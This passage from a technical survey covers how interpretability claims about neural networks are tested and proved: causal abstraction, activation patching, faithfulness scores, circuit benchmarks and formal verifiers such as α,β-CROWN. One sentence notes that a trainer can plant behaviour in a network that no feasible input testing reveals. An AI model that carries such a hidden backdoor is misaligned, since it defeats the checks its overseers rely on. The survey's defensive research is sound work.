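Causal abstraction has an abstraction map but no separate concretization map. Geiger and colleagues suggest using the inverse of the abstraction map, but Palumbo and colleagues object that this may give a set of activations instead of a single one. They also object to the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, because it measures only the share of swaps after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's and never compares internal values directly. If one interpretation has a variable equal to x, and another has 1/x in the same place and inverts it later, every swap gives the same output under both, so both get the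 same score.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

In a compiler proof, the relation between the two programs' states can be as complicated as the proof requires, because it only has to show that the programs behave alike. But for a network, the map from activations to values is part of the claim about what the activations represent. If the map does the computation itself, we learn little about the network from the claim.

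Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, turned this worry into a theorem. Since many variables have no neurons of their own, researchers often apply an invertible function to a layer's activations and look for the variables in the result. The theorem allows this function to be anything and considers only interventions with values from real runs. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it:

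- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if the activations still identify the input, a complicated enough function can look up the value of any variable for that input. If every output is also reachable, the function can map each swapped value to activations that produce the required answer. The theorem doesn't apply to the max(a, b) network because its hidden layer loses the value of a whenever b is larger. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely loses no information about its input in exact arithmetic.

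Their experiments suggest that training can find such functions in practice. One task is to complete a sentence like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The candidate algorithm has a single internal variable, which records the order of the names. With flexible non-linear maps, this algorithm fitted language models perfectly even when they had random weights and could not do the task. It also fitted small trained models that had never learned the task, though less well. With linear maps, the fit generally improved as the model learned.

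These maps worked on new sentences, so they had not simply memorized the training examples. But they failed when the sentences used names absent from training. Testing on unfamiliar inputs is therefore one way to detect a map that performs too much of the computation itself.

### Many interpretations of one network

Simple maps can leave a lot of ambiguity too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these two algorithms have different intermediate values.

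The researchers found 85 circuits, or subsets of the network, that compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations as a series of logic gates, all of them consistent, which here means roughly component equivalence with no errors. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 such places with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

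When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. This fits the idea that training a network on more tasks reduces the number of possible explanations of how it works. XOR is also an extreme case because it has only four distinct inputs, which limits how well tests can distinguish between hypotheses. But a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

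Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this is a problem. An explanation that predicts a network's behaviour or helps people control it may be good enough even if it is not the only one, just as physics has two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to prove that the outputs are right could use any interpretation that passes exact checks. But someone who wants to know whether a network computes a particular value internally has a problem if one valid interpretation contains that value and another does not.

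### Restricting the maps

The most common reply to the theorem is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones. This would rule out the map between x and 1/x. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a linear map cannot turn one variable into the other without errors, because no three points on the curve y = 1/x lie on a straight line.

Restricting the maps to linear ones helps only if networks represent variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do have non-linear representations. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear representations. In other cases, they see no principled way to trade a map's simplicity against its accuracy.

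*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can mislead. In a model's activation space, movement along one direction may reflect some difference between inputs, while a push along another changes the output. Under fairly mild conditions, a linear map can combine the two directions into a single "variable" that passes the swap test, even if the model never uses the first to control the second. The researchers trained such a map to make a model's choice between singular and plural verbs depend on whether the subject was a man or a woman. English has no such rule, so a competent model has no reason to learn one.

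They found the same problem with a more plausible hypothesis. People adding 27 and 64 carry a one from the ones column to the tens column. If a model does the same, replacing its carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work using rotations, a restricted kind of linear map, had failed to find a carry variable in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. With a slightly more flexible linear map, the researchers found a pair of dimensions where swaps had the predicted effect. But when they deleted those two dimensions, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs left it at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence that the model does not rely on this "carry" to add, though it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

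*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two models share an interpretation without writing the interpretation down. The method makes variants of each model by changing parts that do not matter for the task. It then tests whether the internal representations of the two models differ from each other more than those of variants of the same model do. If they do not, the models probably share an interpretation.

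The researchers tried this on six hand-built algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm had high similarity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The four algorithms that sort the list had an average similarity of 0.43 among themselves, but only 0.01 with the two that count. If a small model matched a large one, researchers could study the small one instead. They would still have to interpret it before they had a specification to check either model against.

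## Testing internal steps by changing them

Le and colleagues tested compilers by deleting code that had not run and checking that the output stayed the same. Researchers test interpretations of neural networks similarly, but they change the run instead of the program. They overwrite an activation, let the network finish, and compare the output with what the interpretation predicts.

Such an intervention can distinguish two interpretations that predict the same outputs on ordinary runs. In the max(a, b) network, h1 is positive exactly when a is larger than b. It could be the excess of a over b, or a flag that makes the network return a when it is on and b when it is off. The swap from the previous section overwrites h1 with 7 in a run on a = 3, b = 5. If h1 were a flag, the network would return a, which is 3. It returns 12, which is b + 7, as it should if h1 is the excess of a over b.

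### Patching, interchange and scrubbing

The basic procedure is activation patching. Much of the work on it uses GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model gets a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and should continue with "Mary". Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one attention head (an attention layer has several, which work in parallel) matters for choosing the name:

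1. Run the model on the sentence and record how far the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John".
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", and store the activations.
3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite the head's activation with the stored one.
4. Measure how much the gap between the two logits has shrunk.

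If the gap shrinks a lot, the head normally carries information that the model uses to choose the name. Researchers also patch in the other direction, putting an activation from the original sentence into the corrupted run to see whether the right answer returns. To test a whole circuit, they overwrite everything outside it. The circuit is faithful if the model's behaviour on the task hardly changes.

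Patching can show that h1 affects the network's output, but not what h1 represents. Testing what it represents requires an interchange intervention, which is used in causal abstraction and makes matching swaps in the network and the interpretation.

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed causal scrubbing in 2022. The tester replaces each activation with its value from another input where, according to the interpretation, it has the same meaning. Activations that play no part in the interpretation can come from any input. If the interpretation is right, the network should still do the task about as well as before. For a = 9, b = 2, h1 can come from a = 4, b = 3 under the flag account, because a is larger in both cases. But h1 is only 1 there, so the output falls from 9 to 3. Under the excess account, h1 can come only from inputs with an excess of 7, such as a = 10, b = 3,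 and the output stays at 9.

A very detailed interpretation can pass this test too easily. If someone claimed that h1 records both a and b exactly, no other input would give h1 the same meaning, so there would be nothing to swap. Palumbo and colleagues object that causal scrubbing, like interchange tests, compares only outputs. A full test also often takes too much computation, because it treats every path from input to output separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*).

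### Scores that depend on the replacement

When researchers test a circuit, they may overwrite activations with zero, their average over many inputs, or their values from one other input. Suppose every test of the max(a, b) network has b = 5. For a = 9, h1 is 4 and h2 is 5. Overwriting h2 with 0 changes the output from 9 to 4, so h2 looks essential. Overwriting it with its average, or with its value from another test, makes h2 look irrelevant. The output still depends on h2, but these replacements change nothing because h2 is 5 in every test.

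Miller and colleagues measured how such choices affect the best-known circuit in a language model, which Kevin Wang and others had found by hand for the IOI task. Roughly, some of its heads detect the repeated name, others pass this on, and the last ones raise the logits of the names that were not repeated. The circuit's faithfulness score is the gap between the two names' logits when only the circuit is intact, as a percentage of the full model's gap. Wang's team reported 87%. They got this figure by overwriting the outputs of whole components with averages, and only at the positions in the sentence that did not belong to the circuit.

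When Miller's team overwrote single connections between components instead, the score was much higher. It was lower with activations from individual sentences than with averages, and lower again when they overwrote every position. The version closest to Wang's description of the circuit had a median score well over 100%, which means the circuit favored the right name by a wider margin than the full model did. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages.

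The score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit gaps on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Adding up the gaps first gives 5 out of 5, or 100%, even though the circuit matches the model on neither sentence. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. The IOI circuit's scores on individual sentences also varied widely in real data. The middle half covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent.

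Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They do not think there is a single right method. Overwriting activations with zeros tests everything the model needs for the task, including whatever makes it produce a name at all. Overwriting them with averages from similar sentences tests only how the model chooses between names. The choice of replacement is therefore part of the specification, and a faithfulness score means little unless that choice is stated.

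### Statistical tests and worst cases

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs (between 40% and 60%).
- **Independence:** once the circuit is knocked out, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's performance.
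- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that the researchers had added at random.

They applied these tests to six published circuits. Two were in networks that researchers had built to contain them, and both passed all three tests. The other four were found in trained networks. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the tests of independence and minimality, and one for completing the documentation of Python functions passed only minimality. The IOI circuit failed all three tests, as did a circuit for continuing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

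Passing the equivalence and independence tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both tests assume that the circuit is ideal unless the data show otherwise. Shi and colleagues also did not measure how often a bad circuit passes. A circuit that fails can still have value. The IOI and greater-than circuits, for example, were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

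uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which a circuit does worst. They combined 1,000 ordinary inputs with 1,000 corrupted ones and compared the circuit's predictions with the model's for all million pairs. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model were certain of the next word, a divergence of 5 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of a few percent at most.

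| Circuit | Strict tests passed | Connections that can go without loss | Average divergence | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0 of 3 | about 20% | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Greater-than | 0 of 3 | about 50% | 2.09 | 5.31 |
| Python documentation | 1 of 3 | a few | 3.91 | 12.07 |

The greater-than circuit failed every strict test but did best here. Even in its ten worst cases, its top prediction matched the model's. It seems to be a reliable circuit with many unnecessary parts. The IOI circuit often did worst on sentences about giving someone a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. The test sentences used only eight different objects, so there may well be other similar failures. Some of the divergence may also come from the design of the test. The corrupted sentences could differ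 in their objects and places as well as their names, which the original tests of the circuit did not allow.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) tries to make such comparisons uniform with a benchmark of four tasks and five models. One part compares methods for finding circuits. The two best approaches were estimating the effect of each patch from gradients instead of carrying it out, and training a mask that selects which parts of the model to keep. The other part compares methods for finding a variable inside a vector of activations. A supervised method, which learns the variable's location from examples of how the variable should behave, did best. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few active features, did no better than the raw neurons.

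Research teams then competed on this benchmark in a shared task. The organizers measured faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes and took the area under the curve, so that the results would not depend on one size. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and discarding components whose contribution was unstable both helped. Non-linear methods brought large improvements in the search for variables. These improvements are harder to interpret, because Sutter and colleagues had shown that a flexible enough non-linear map can find almost any variable, even in a network with random weights.

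### Networks with a known answer

In software testing, a test oracle is a way to recognize the right result. Csmith's users got one by comparing several compilers, but researchers who test a tool for finding circuits usually have none, because nobody knows which circuit is right. They have often treated circuits found by hand as correct. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) checked the IOI circuit on 10,000 sentences and found that some components outside it affected the answer more than some inside it. Swapping the output of GPT-2's first MLP layer spoiled the answer 99.9% of the time, yet an earlier comparison of tools had counted this layer as outside the circuit.

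A partial remedy is to build a network from a known program. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Others select certain positions and average their values, as attention does. This is how a RASP program finds the proportion of x's so far in the text "xacx":

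| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | x | a | c | x |
| Is it an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average up to this position | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Tracr builds a graph of the program's operations and computes which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation into an attention or MLP block, using a hand-designed library of blocks, and assigns the blocks to layers. Each variable gets directions in the residual stream that no other variable uses. Finally, Tracr writes out the weight matrices.

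The residual stream for the program above has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the answer to "is it an x?", and one holds the running proportion. The abstraction map is therefore known in advance, so anyone can check whether an interpretability tool finds it.

Tools do quite well at recovering the RASP programs from which these networks were compiled. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to do this from the weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it wrote behaved the same as the originals.

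But even when the program is known, the right circuit depends on what the tester overwrites values with. In the network that computes the proportion of x's, one connection takes the input directly to the attention layer that does the averaging. The network uses this connection only for the positions of the characters, which are the same for every text. The connection is therefore necessary if the tester overwrites its values with zeros, but not if the replacements come from another text. An earlier comparison counted the connection as part of the correct circuit but tested three tools that used or approximated replacements from other inputs, so the tools appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues removed the mismatch, all three found the circuit perfectly.

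The main objection to Tracr networks is that they are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and their variables never overlap. Sun and Toneva add that the networks often have more layers than they need. A tool could do well on Tracr networks by relying on the zeros and the separate variables.

For InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new networks to contain known circuits. They combined three kinds of training. The first is ordinary training, which rewards correct answers. The second, interchange training, makes the same swap in the new network and in the known algorithm and penalizes any difference between their outputs. The third, which the researchers introduced, swaps activations outside the circuit and penalizes any change in the output. Without it, parts that were supposed to be irrelevant still affected the answer. They trained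 the 16 networks for their main comparison until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example. The full collection has 86 networks, all but one based on Tracr programs. In the network they compared most closely, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinary trained network.

This larger set of examples revealed differences between tools that did not appear in earlier comparisons. ACDC, a tool that patches one connection at a time and drops those with little effect, had looked about as good as subnetwork probing, which trains a mask. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. A method that estimates the effects from gradients did poorly in its simplest form, but a refined version was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

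InterpBench's networks are artificial in their own ways. Their gradients are unusually small, possibly because of the strict training, and Gupta and colleagues think this could explain why some gradient-based tools did badly. Which components count as part of the circuit also depends on the kind of test. In one network, replacing the activation of a component outside the circuit with its activation from another input never changed the output, but setting it to zero changed the output on 75% of inputs for the median component. Each network is also very small and performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues see the benchmark as a minimum standard, since a tool that fails to find the circuit here will not find the right one in a large language model.

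### Counting active neurons

Conventional software testers also measure coverage, such as the share of a program's lines that at least one test has executed, because a test can't expose a bug in a line that never runs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to neural networks with neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds some threshold on at least one test input. DeepXplore searches for inputs that activate new neurons and also make several networks trained for the same task disagree (a form of differential testing). It found thousands of errors, including road scenes in which a driving network would have steered into a guardrail.

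Those errors were real, but disagreement between networks identified them. Later studies found little sign that high coverage makes a test set better. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of natural inputs in it that the network got wrong. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated tests specifically to raise coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and to inputs that were less natural.

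The max(a, b) network suggests why. With a threshold of 0, the inputs a = 9, b = 2 and a = −1, b = −4 together give 100% coverage, since the first activates h1 and h2 and the second activates h1 and h3. Neither exposes the rounding error at a = 1, b = −100,000,000. A line of ordinary code that has never run is completely untested, but a network carries out nearly the same arithmetic on every input. Its errors therefore depend on the sizes and combinations of activations, which a count of active neurons doesn't measure.

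### Rare inputs

Suppose someone proposes h1 and h2 as a circuit for max(a, b), leaving out h3. If b is positive in every test, the circuit gives the right answer every time, whichever replacement is used for h3, because h3 is always 0. But for a = −1 and b = −4, the circuit returns 3 instead of −1.

More tests of the same kind would not help here, and they help only slowly when failures are possible but rare. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that 1,049 random tests are enough to find, with 95% confidence, an error bound that holds for at least 99% of inputs. This does not limit the error on the remaining 1%. About 99% of the time, 10,000 random tests would miss an input that comes up once in a million draws.

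Failures may also be deliberate. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a network can plant behaviour that no feasible amount of testing on inputs will reveal.

A circuit that matches a network on the tested inputs may not match it on nearby ones. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) took circuits that had matched small image networks on sampled inputs and used a network verifier to check every input in a small region around those samples. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits remained faithful throughout the region.

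## Proving bounds on every intermediate value

A network verifier takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition that describes a bad output. It either finds a counterexample, which is an input that meets the first condition and produces a bad output, or proves that none exists. To show that the max(a, b) network never returns more than 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, a user would give 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 1 as the input condition and "output > 1" as the bad output.

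For image classifiers, the usual property to verify is robustness, which means that small changes to a picture never change the predicted class. If a small colour picture consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, and each may go up or down by 1, the picture has up to 3^3072 versions, too many to test. A verifier checks them all at once by working out which values each activation can take.

### Intervals, lines and cases

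The simplest method computes a range for every activation, one layer at a time. If a and b lie between 0 and 1, then a − b lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. h2 equals b, so it has the same range, and h3 is always 0. Adding the largest values gives an upper bound of 2 on the output. This bound is correct but loose, since the output never exceeds 1. The method bounds h1 and h2 separately, even though both depend on b. h1 can reach 1 only if b is 0, and then h2 is also 0.

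Linear bounds keep some of this information. They bound each activation by an expression in the inputs instead of a fixed number. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. (For a range from l to u with 0 in between, the line is u(x − l)/(u − l).) Applying this to h1 gives:

output ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + b = (a + b + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5

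Part of the b in h2 now cancels with the −b in h1. The remaining error comes from the line, which allows h1 to be 1/2 at a = b = 1, where h1 is actually 0.

To remove this error, the verifier splits the problem on the sign of a − b. If a is at least b, h1 equals a − b and the output is a, which is at most 1. If a is smaller, h1 is 0 and the output is b, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover the whole region, so the bound is now exactly 1. Branch and bound repeats this process. The verifier splits a case, bounds each half, drops any half whose bound is good enough, and splits the others again. Here it needs to split only h1, because the inputs to h2 and h3 never change sign in this region.

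A verifier can split the input ranges instead. Cutting the ranges of a and b into ten pieces each gives 100 boxes, and computing interval bounds on each box lowers the overall upper bound to 1.1. More pieces bring the bound closer to 1, but it never reaches 1. Splitting can work well for a network with a few inputs, but halving each of 3,072 input ranges once would produce 2^3072 boxes.

Choosing better bounding lines can also make a split unnecessary. ReLU(x) is never below sx for any slope s between 0 and 1, so the verifier can use any slope in that range. Suppose we want to prove that the output is never less than a. The lower bound on h1 is s(a − b), so the output minus a is at least (1 − s)(b − a). With s = 0 this bound could be as low as −1, which is too low for the proof, but s = 1 makes it 0 and completes the proof without any cases. Proving that the output is never less than b requires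 s = 0, so no single value of s works for both properties.

### Why some cases are hard

An activation pattern records which neurons are on and which are off for a given input. A network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2^n patterns, as *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) points out, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons. Good bounds can rule out most patterns, a large group at a time, but this doesn't always work.

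Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. One half of the proof shows that the problem belongs to the class NP. A ReLU network is linear for any fixed activation pattern, so given the pattern of a counterexample, a standard method called linear programming can find the counterexample quickly.

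Verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, because any 3-SAT puzzle can be turned into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle asks whether some assignment of true or false to its variables makes every clause true, where each clause has three variables. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 meaning true and 0 meaning false. For the clause (x1 or x2 or not x3), a neuron computes ReLU(x3 − x1 − x2), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, provided that the inputs are all 0 or 1. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The second output adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over the variables, which is 0 if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0, so a verifier that was fast on every network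 could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

The result concerns the worst case, and trained networks are often easier to verify. Verifiers differ mainly in how they try to avoid the worst case. Katz's team introduced Reluplex in 2017. Reluplex and its successor, Marabou, extend the simplex method for linear programming to ReLU constraints and split a neuron into cases only when they have to. Other tools use abstract interpretation, a technique for analyzing ordinary programs. They pass a whole set of values through the network, using a shape that is easy to compute with and always contains the true set. The simplest such shape is a box. A zonotope lets several activations share terms, so b can cancel as it did above.

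α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds on a graphics processor (GPU). The α refers to using gradients to choose the slopes, and the β refers to using the conditions from each split when computing the bounds. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of "on" and "off" states is impossible, it records that combination so that it never tries it again.

*Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes complete from incomplete verifiers. Given enough time, a complete verifier proves or disproves any property it checks. An incomplete verifier, such as one that uses linear bounds without splitting, may fail to prove a true property, but it usually works on larger networks and more kinds of nonlinear function.

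### What verifiers can handle

Verifiers compete each year in VNN-COMP, on equally priced hardware and with a time limit for each problem. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN correctly settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). This was its team's sixth win in a row. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reports the fourth, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the fifth.

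The organizers also entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, about a quarter as many proofs as α,β-CROWN. The comparison isn't exact because SuperSimple ran without a GPU, but it suggests that finding counterexamples is now much easier than proving that none exist.

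The problems come from networks of very different sizes:

| Benchmark | Network | Typical property |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 networks of 300 neurons, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | the right kind of advice for whole ranges of positions and speeds |
| safeNLP | about 4,000 parameters, classifies sentences | the same class for every point in a box that contains a sentence's rewordings |
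| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers, up to 76,000 parameters | the same class if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million parameters | the same class after small changes to a picture |
| VGG16 | 138 million parameters | the same class after changes to anything from one pixel to the whole picture |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to what a verifier can prove about it. Changing one pixel of a VGG16 input may leave most of the network's neurons firmly on or off, so the verifier has few cases to split. Success rates also depend on which problems the benchmark's designers choose. Kaulen and colleagues explain that, for the vision transformers, the designers kept the networks shallow and narrow, replaced one standard component with a simpler one, and discarded pictures on which basic methods already gave an answer. The 94% success rate of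 α,β-CROWN is therefore not an estimate for networks in general.

Harder problems are common. One of the organizers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, all trained to make proofs easier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It timed out on 2,994 of the questions overall, and on 14% of those for the worst network. Most of these properties also cover only a small neighbourhood around one input. The cersyve benchmark contains safety properties of controllers that must hold for every state within stated limits, but its systems have only two to six state variables.

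Verifiers can also be wrong. The designers of some 2026 benchmarks, including networks built from random 3-SAT formulas, know the correct answers in advance. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools. These included one for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, and 955 for a new tool with a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. They recorded none for the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months.

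Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, except in borderline cases where rounding matters. But when a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, users have to trust the verifier's entire code. The organizers' long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Proving that a circuit matches its network

All the properties in the table concern outputs. The verifier bounds the internal activations only to reach a conclusion about the output, and its bounds are little help in working out what the activations mean. In the max(a, b) network, for example, the range from 0 to 1 for h1 is consistent with both the excess account and the flag account.

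Hadad and colleagues found a way to prove properties of a network's internal parts. Their siamese encoding places the full network beside a copy in which everything outside the circuit being tested has a fixed value, such as zero. Both receive the same input and are treated as one larger network with two sets of outputs. The verifier then searches the chosen region for an input that makes the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ. If no such input exists, the circuit is input-robust.

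The earlier circuit of h1 and h2, which leaves out h3, goes wrong only when b is negative, so it would pass a test at b = 0.02. But if b can move by 0.1 in either direction, it can reach −0.08, where the outputs differ by 0.08. This is more than δ = 0.05, so the verifier rejects the circuit.

The combined network can be harder to bound than either half. For a and b between 0 and 1, the circuit and the network always give the same output, but interval bounds put each output between 0 and 2 and so allow a difference of up to 2. The verifier has to keep track that both halves are doing the same arithmetic on the same input.

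Hadad and colleagues also check the values that a tester writes over the parts of the network outside the circuit. In the earlier example, h2 looked irrelevant because b was 5 in every test. Suppose instead that the replacement for h2 can come from any input with b between 4 and 6. For a = 9 and b = 5, the network returns 9, but the circuit without h2 can return anything from 8 to 10. The output of a patching-robust circuit must stay within δ of the network's output for every such replacement.

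The siamese encoding checks this by giving its two halves different inputs. The circuit runs on a fixed example, the full network runs on any input in the region, and the circuit's missing activations come from the full network. Another version checks both kinds of robustness at once. The 2026 competition introduced a specification format that can describe several networks together, which may make such comparisons easier to state directly.

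### What makes a circuit minimal

The whole network always matches itself, so a guarantee of faithfulness is more informative for a small circuit. "Small" can mean several things, and Hadad and colleagues distinguish four of them with a toy network. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which are 0 or 1, and six components:

v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2, v6 = x2 XOR x2 = 0

The output is the XOR of all six, which equals x2 because the duplicates cancel. A circuit here is faithful if the XOR of its components is also x2 for every input.

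| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit | v1 to v6 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 |

A locally minimal circuit can still contain a smaller circuit that gives the right answer. In the circuit v1, v2, v3, removing any one component gives a wrong answer, but removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is right. Hadad and colleagues give v1 to v5 as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but this circuit is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five components changes the output. Adding v6, which is always 0 and can be removed without changing the output, gives a circuit that is quasi-minimal but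 not locally minimal.

The circuits {v1} and {v2, v4} share no components, yet both are faithful and subset-minimal. Proving that a circuit has these properties therefore does not remove the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found.

Hadad and colleagues find circuits with a greedy algorithm. It starts with the whole network and goes through the components one at a time, usually from the last layer to the first, removing a component if the verifier can prove that what remains is still faithful. One pass through a network of 72 components takes 72 proof attempts. Repeating the passes until no more components can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but could take up to 2,628 attempts.

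A binary search needs far fewer checks, only seven for 72 components. It puts the components in order and looks for a point where removing everything before it is safe, but removing one more component is not. This guarantees only quasi-minimality.

A single pass of the greedy algorithm gives a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Monotonicity does not always hold. In a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, the last term alone gives the right answer, but adding just the first ReLU makes the answer wrong for positive x.

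Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic under three conditions. Faithfulness must require both kinds of robustness, the replacements must come from a region at least as large as the input region, and it must be possible to combine activations from different inputs in that region freely. The last condition is hard to meet. In the max(a, b) network, if b can be positive or negative, h2 can be 5 on one input and h3 can be 3 on another, but no single input produces both.

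Finding the smallest circuit is harder still. A network with 72 components has about 5 × 10^21 possible circuits, and checking even one can be NP-hard. In 2025, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham found that many versions of the circuit discovery problem are intractable. They proposed a more modest goal, quasi-minimality, and the binary search that achieves it.

Hadad and colleagues find a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit by looking for small groups of components whose removal from the full network leaves a circuit that is not faithful. If faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each such group, so no faithful circuit can be smaller than the smallest set that does this. If the verifier can prove that this set is itself faithful, it is the smallest possible circuit. Finding the set is another NP-complete problem,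 but existing solvers often handle it well. In tests on handwritten digits, using groups of up to three components, some of the greedy algorithm's circuits matched the lower bound.

### Results on small image networks

The main experiments used four networks with 8 to 72 components, either neurons or convolutional filters (units that detect the same pattern anywhere in a picture). The researchers ran the greedy algorithm twice on each network. One run removed a component if the circuit still matched the network on sampled inputs, and the other required a proof from α,β-CROWN.

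| Task | Average circuit size, sampling | Average circuit size, proof | Sampled circuits that were input-robust | Average time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
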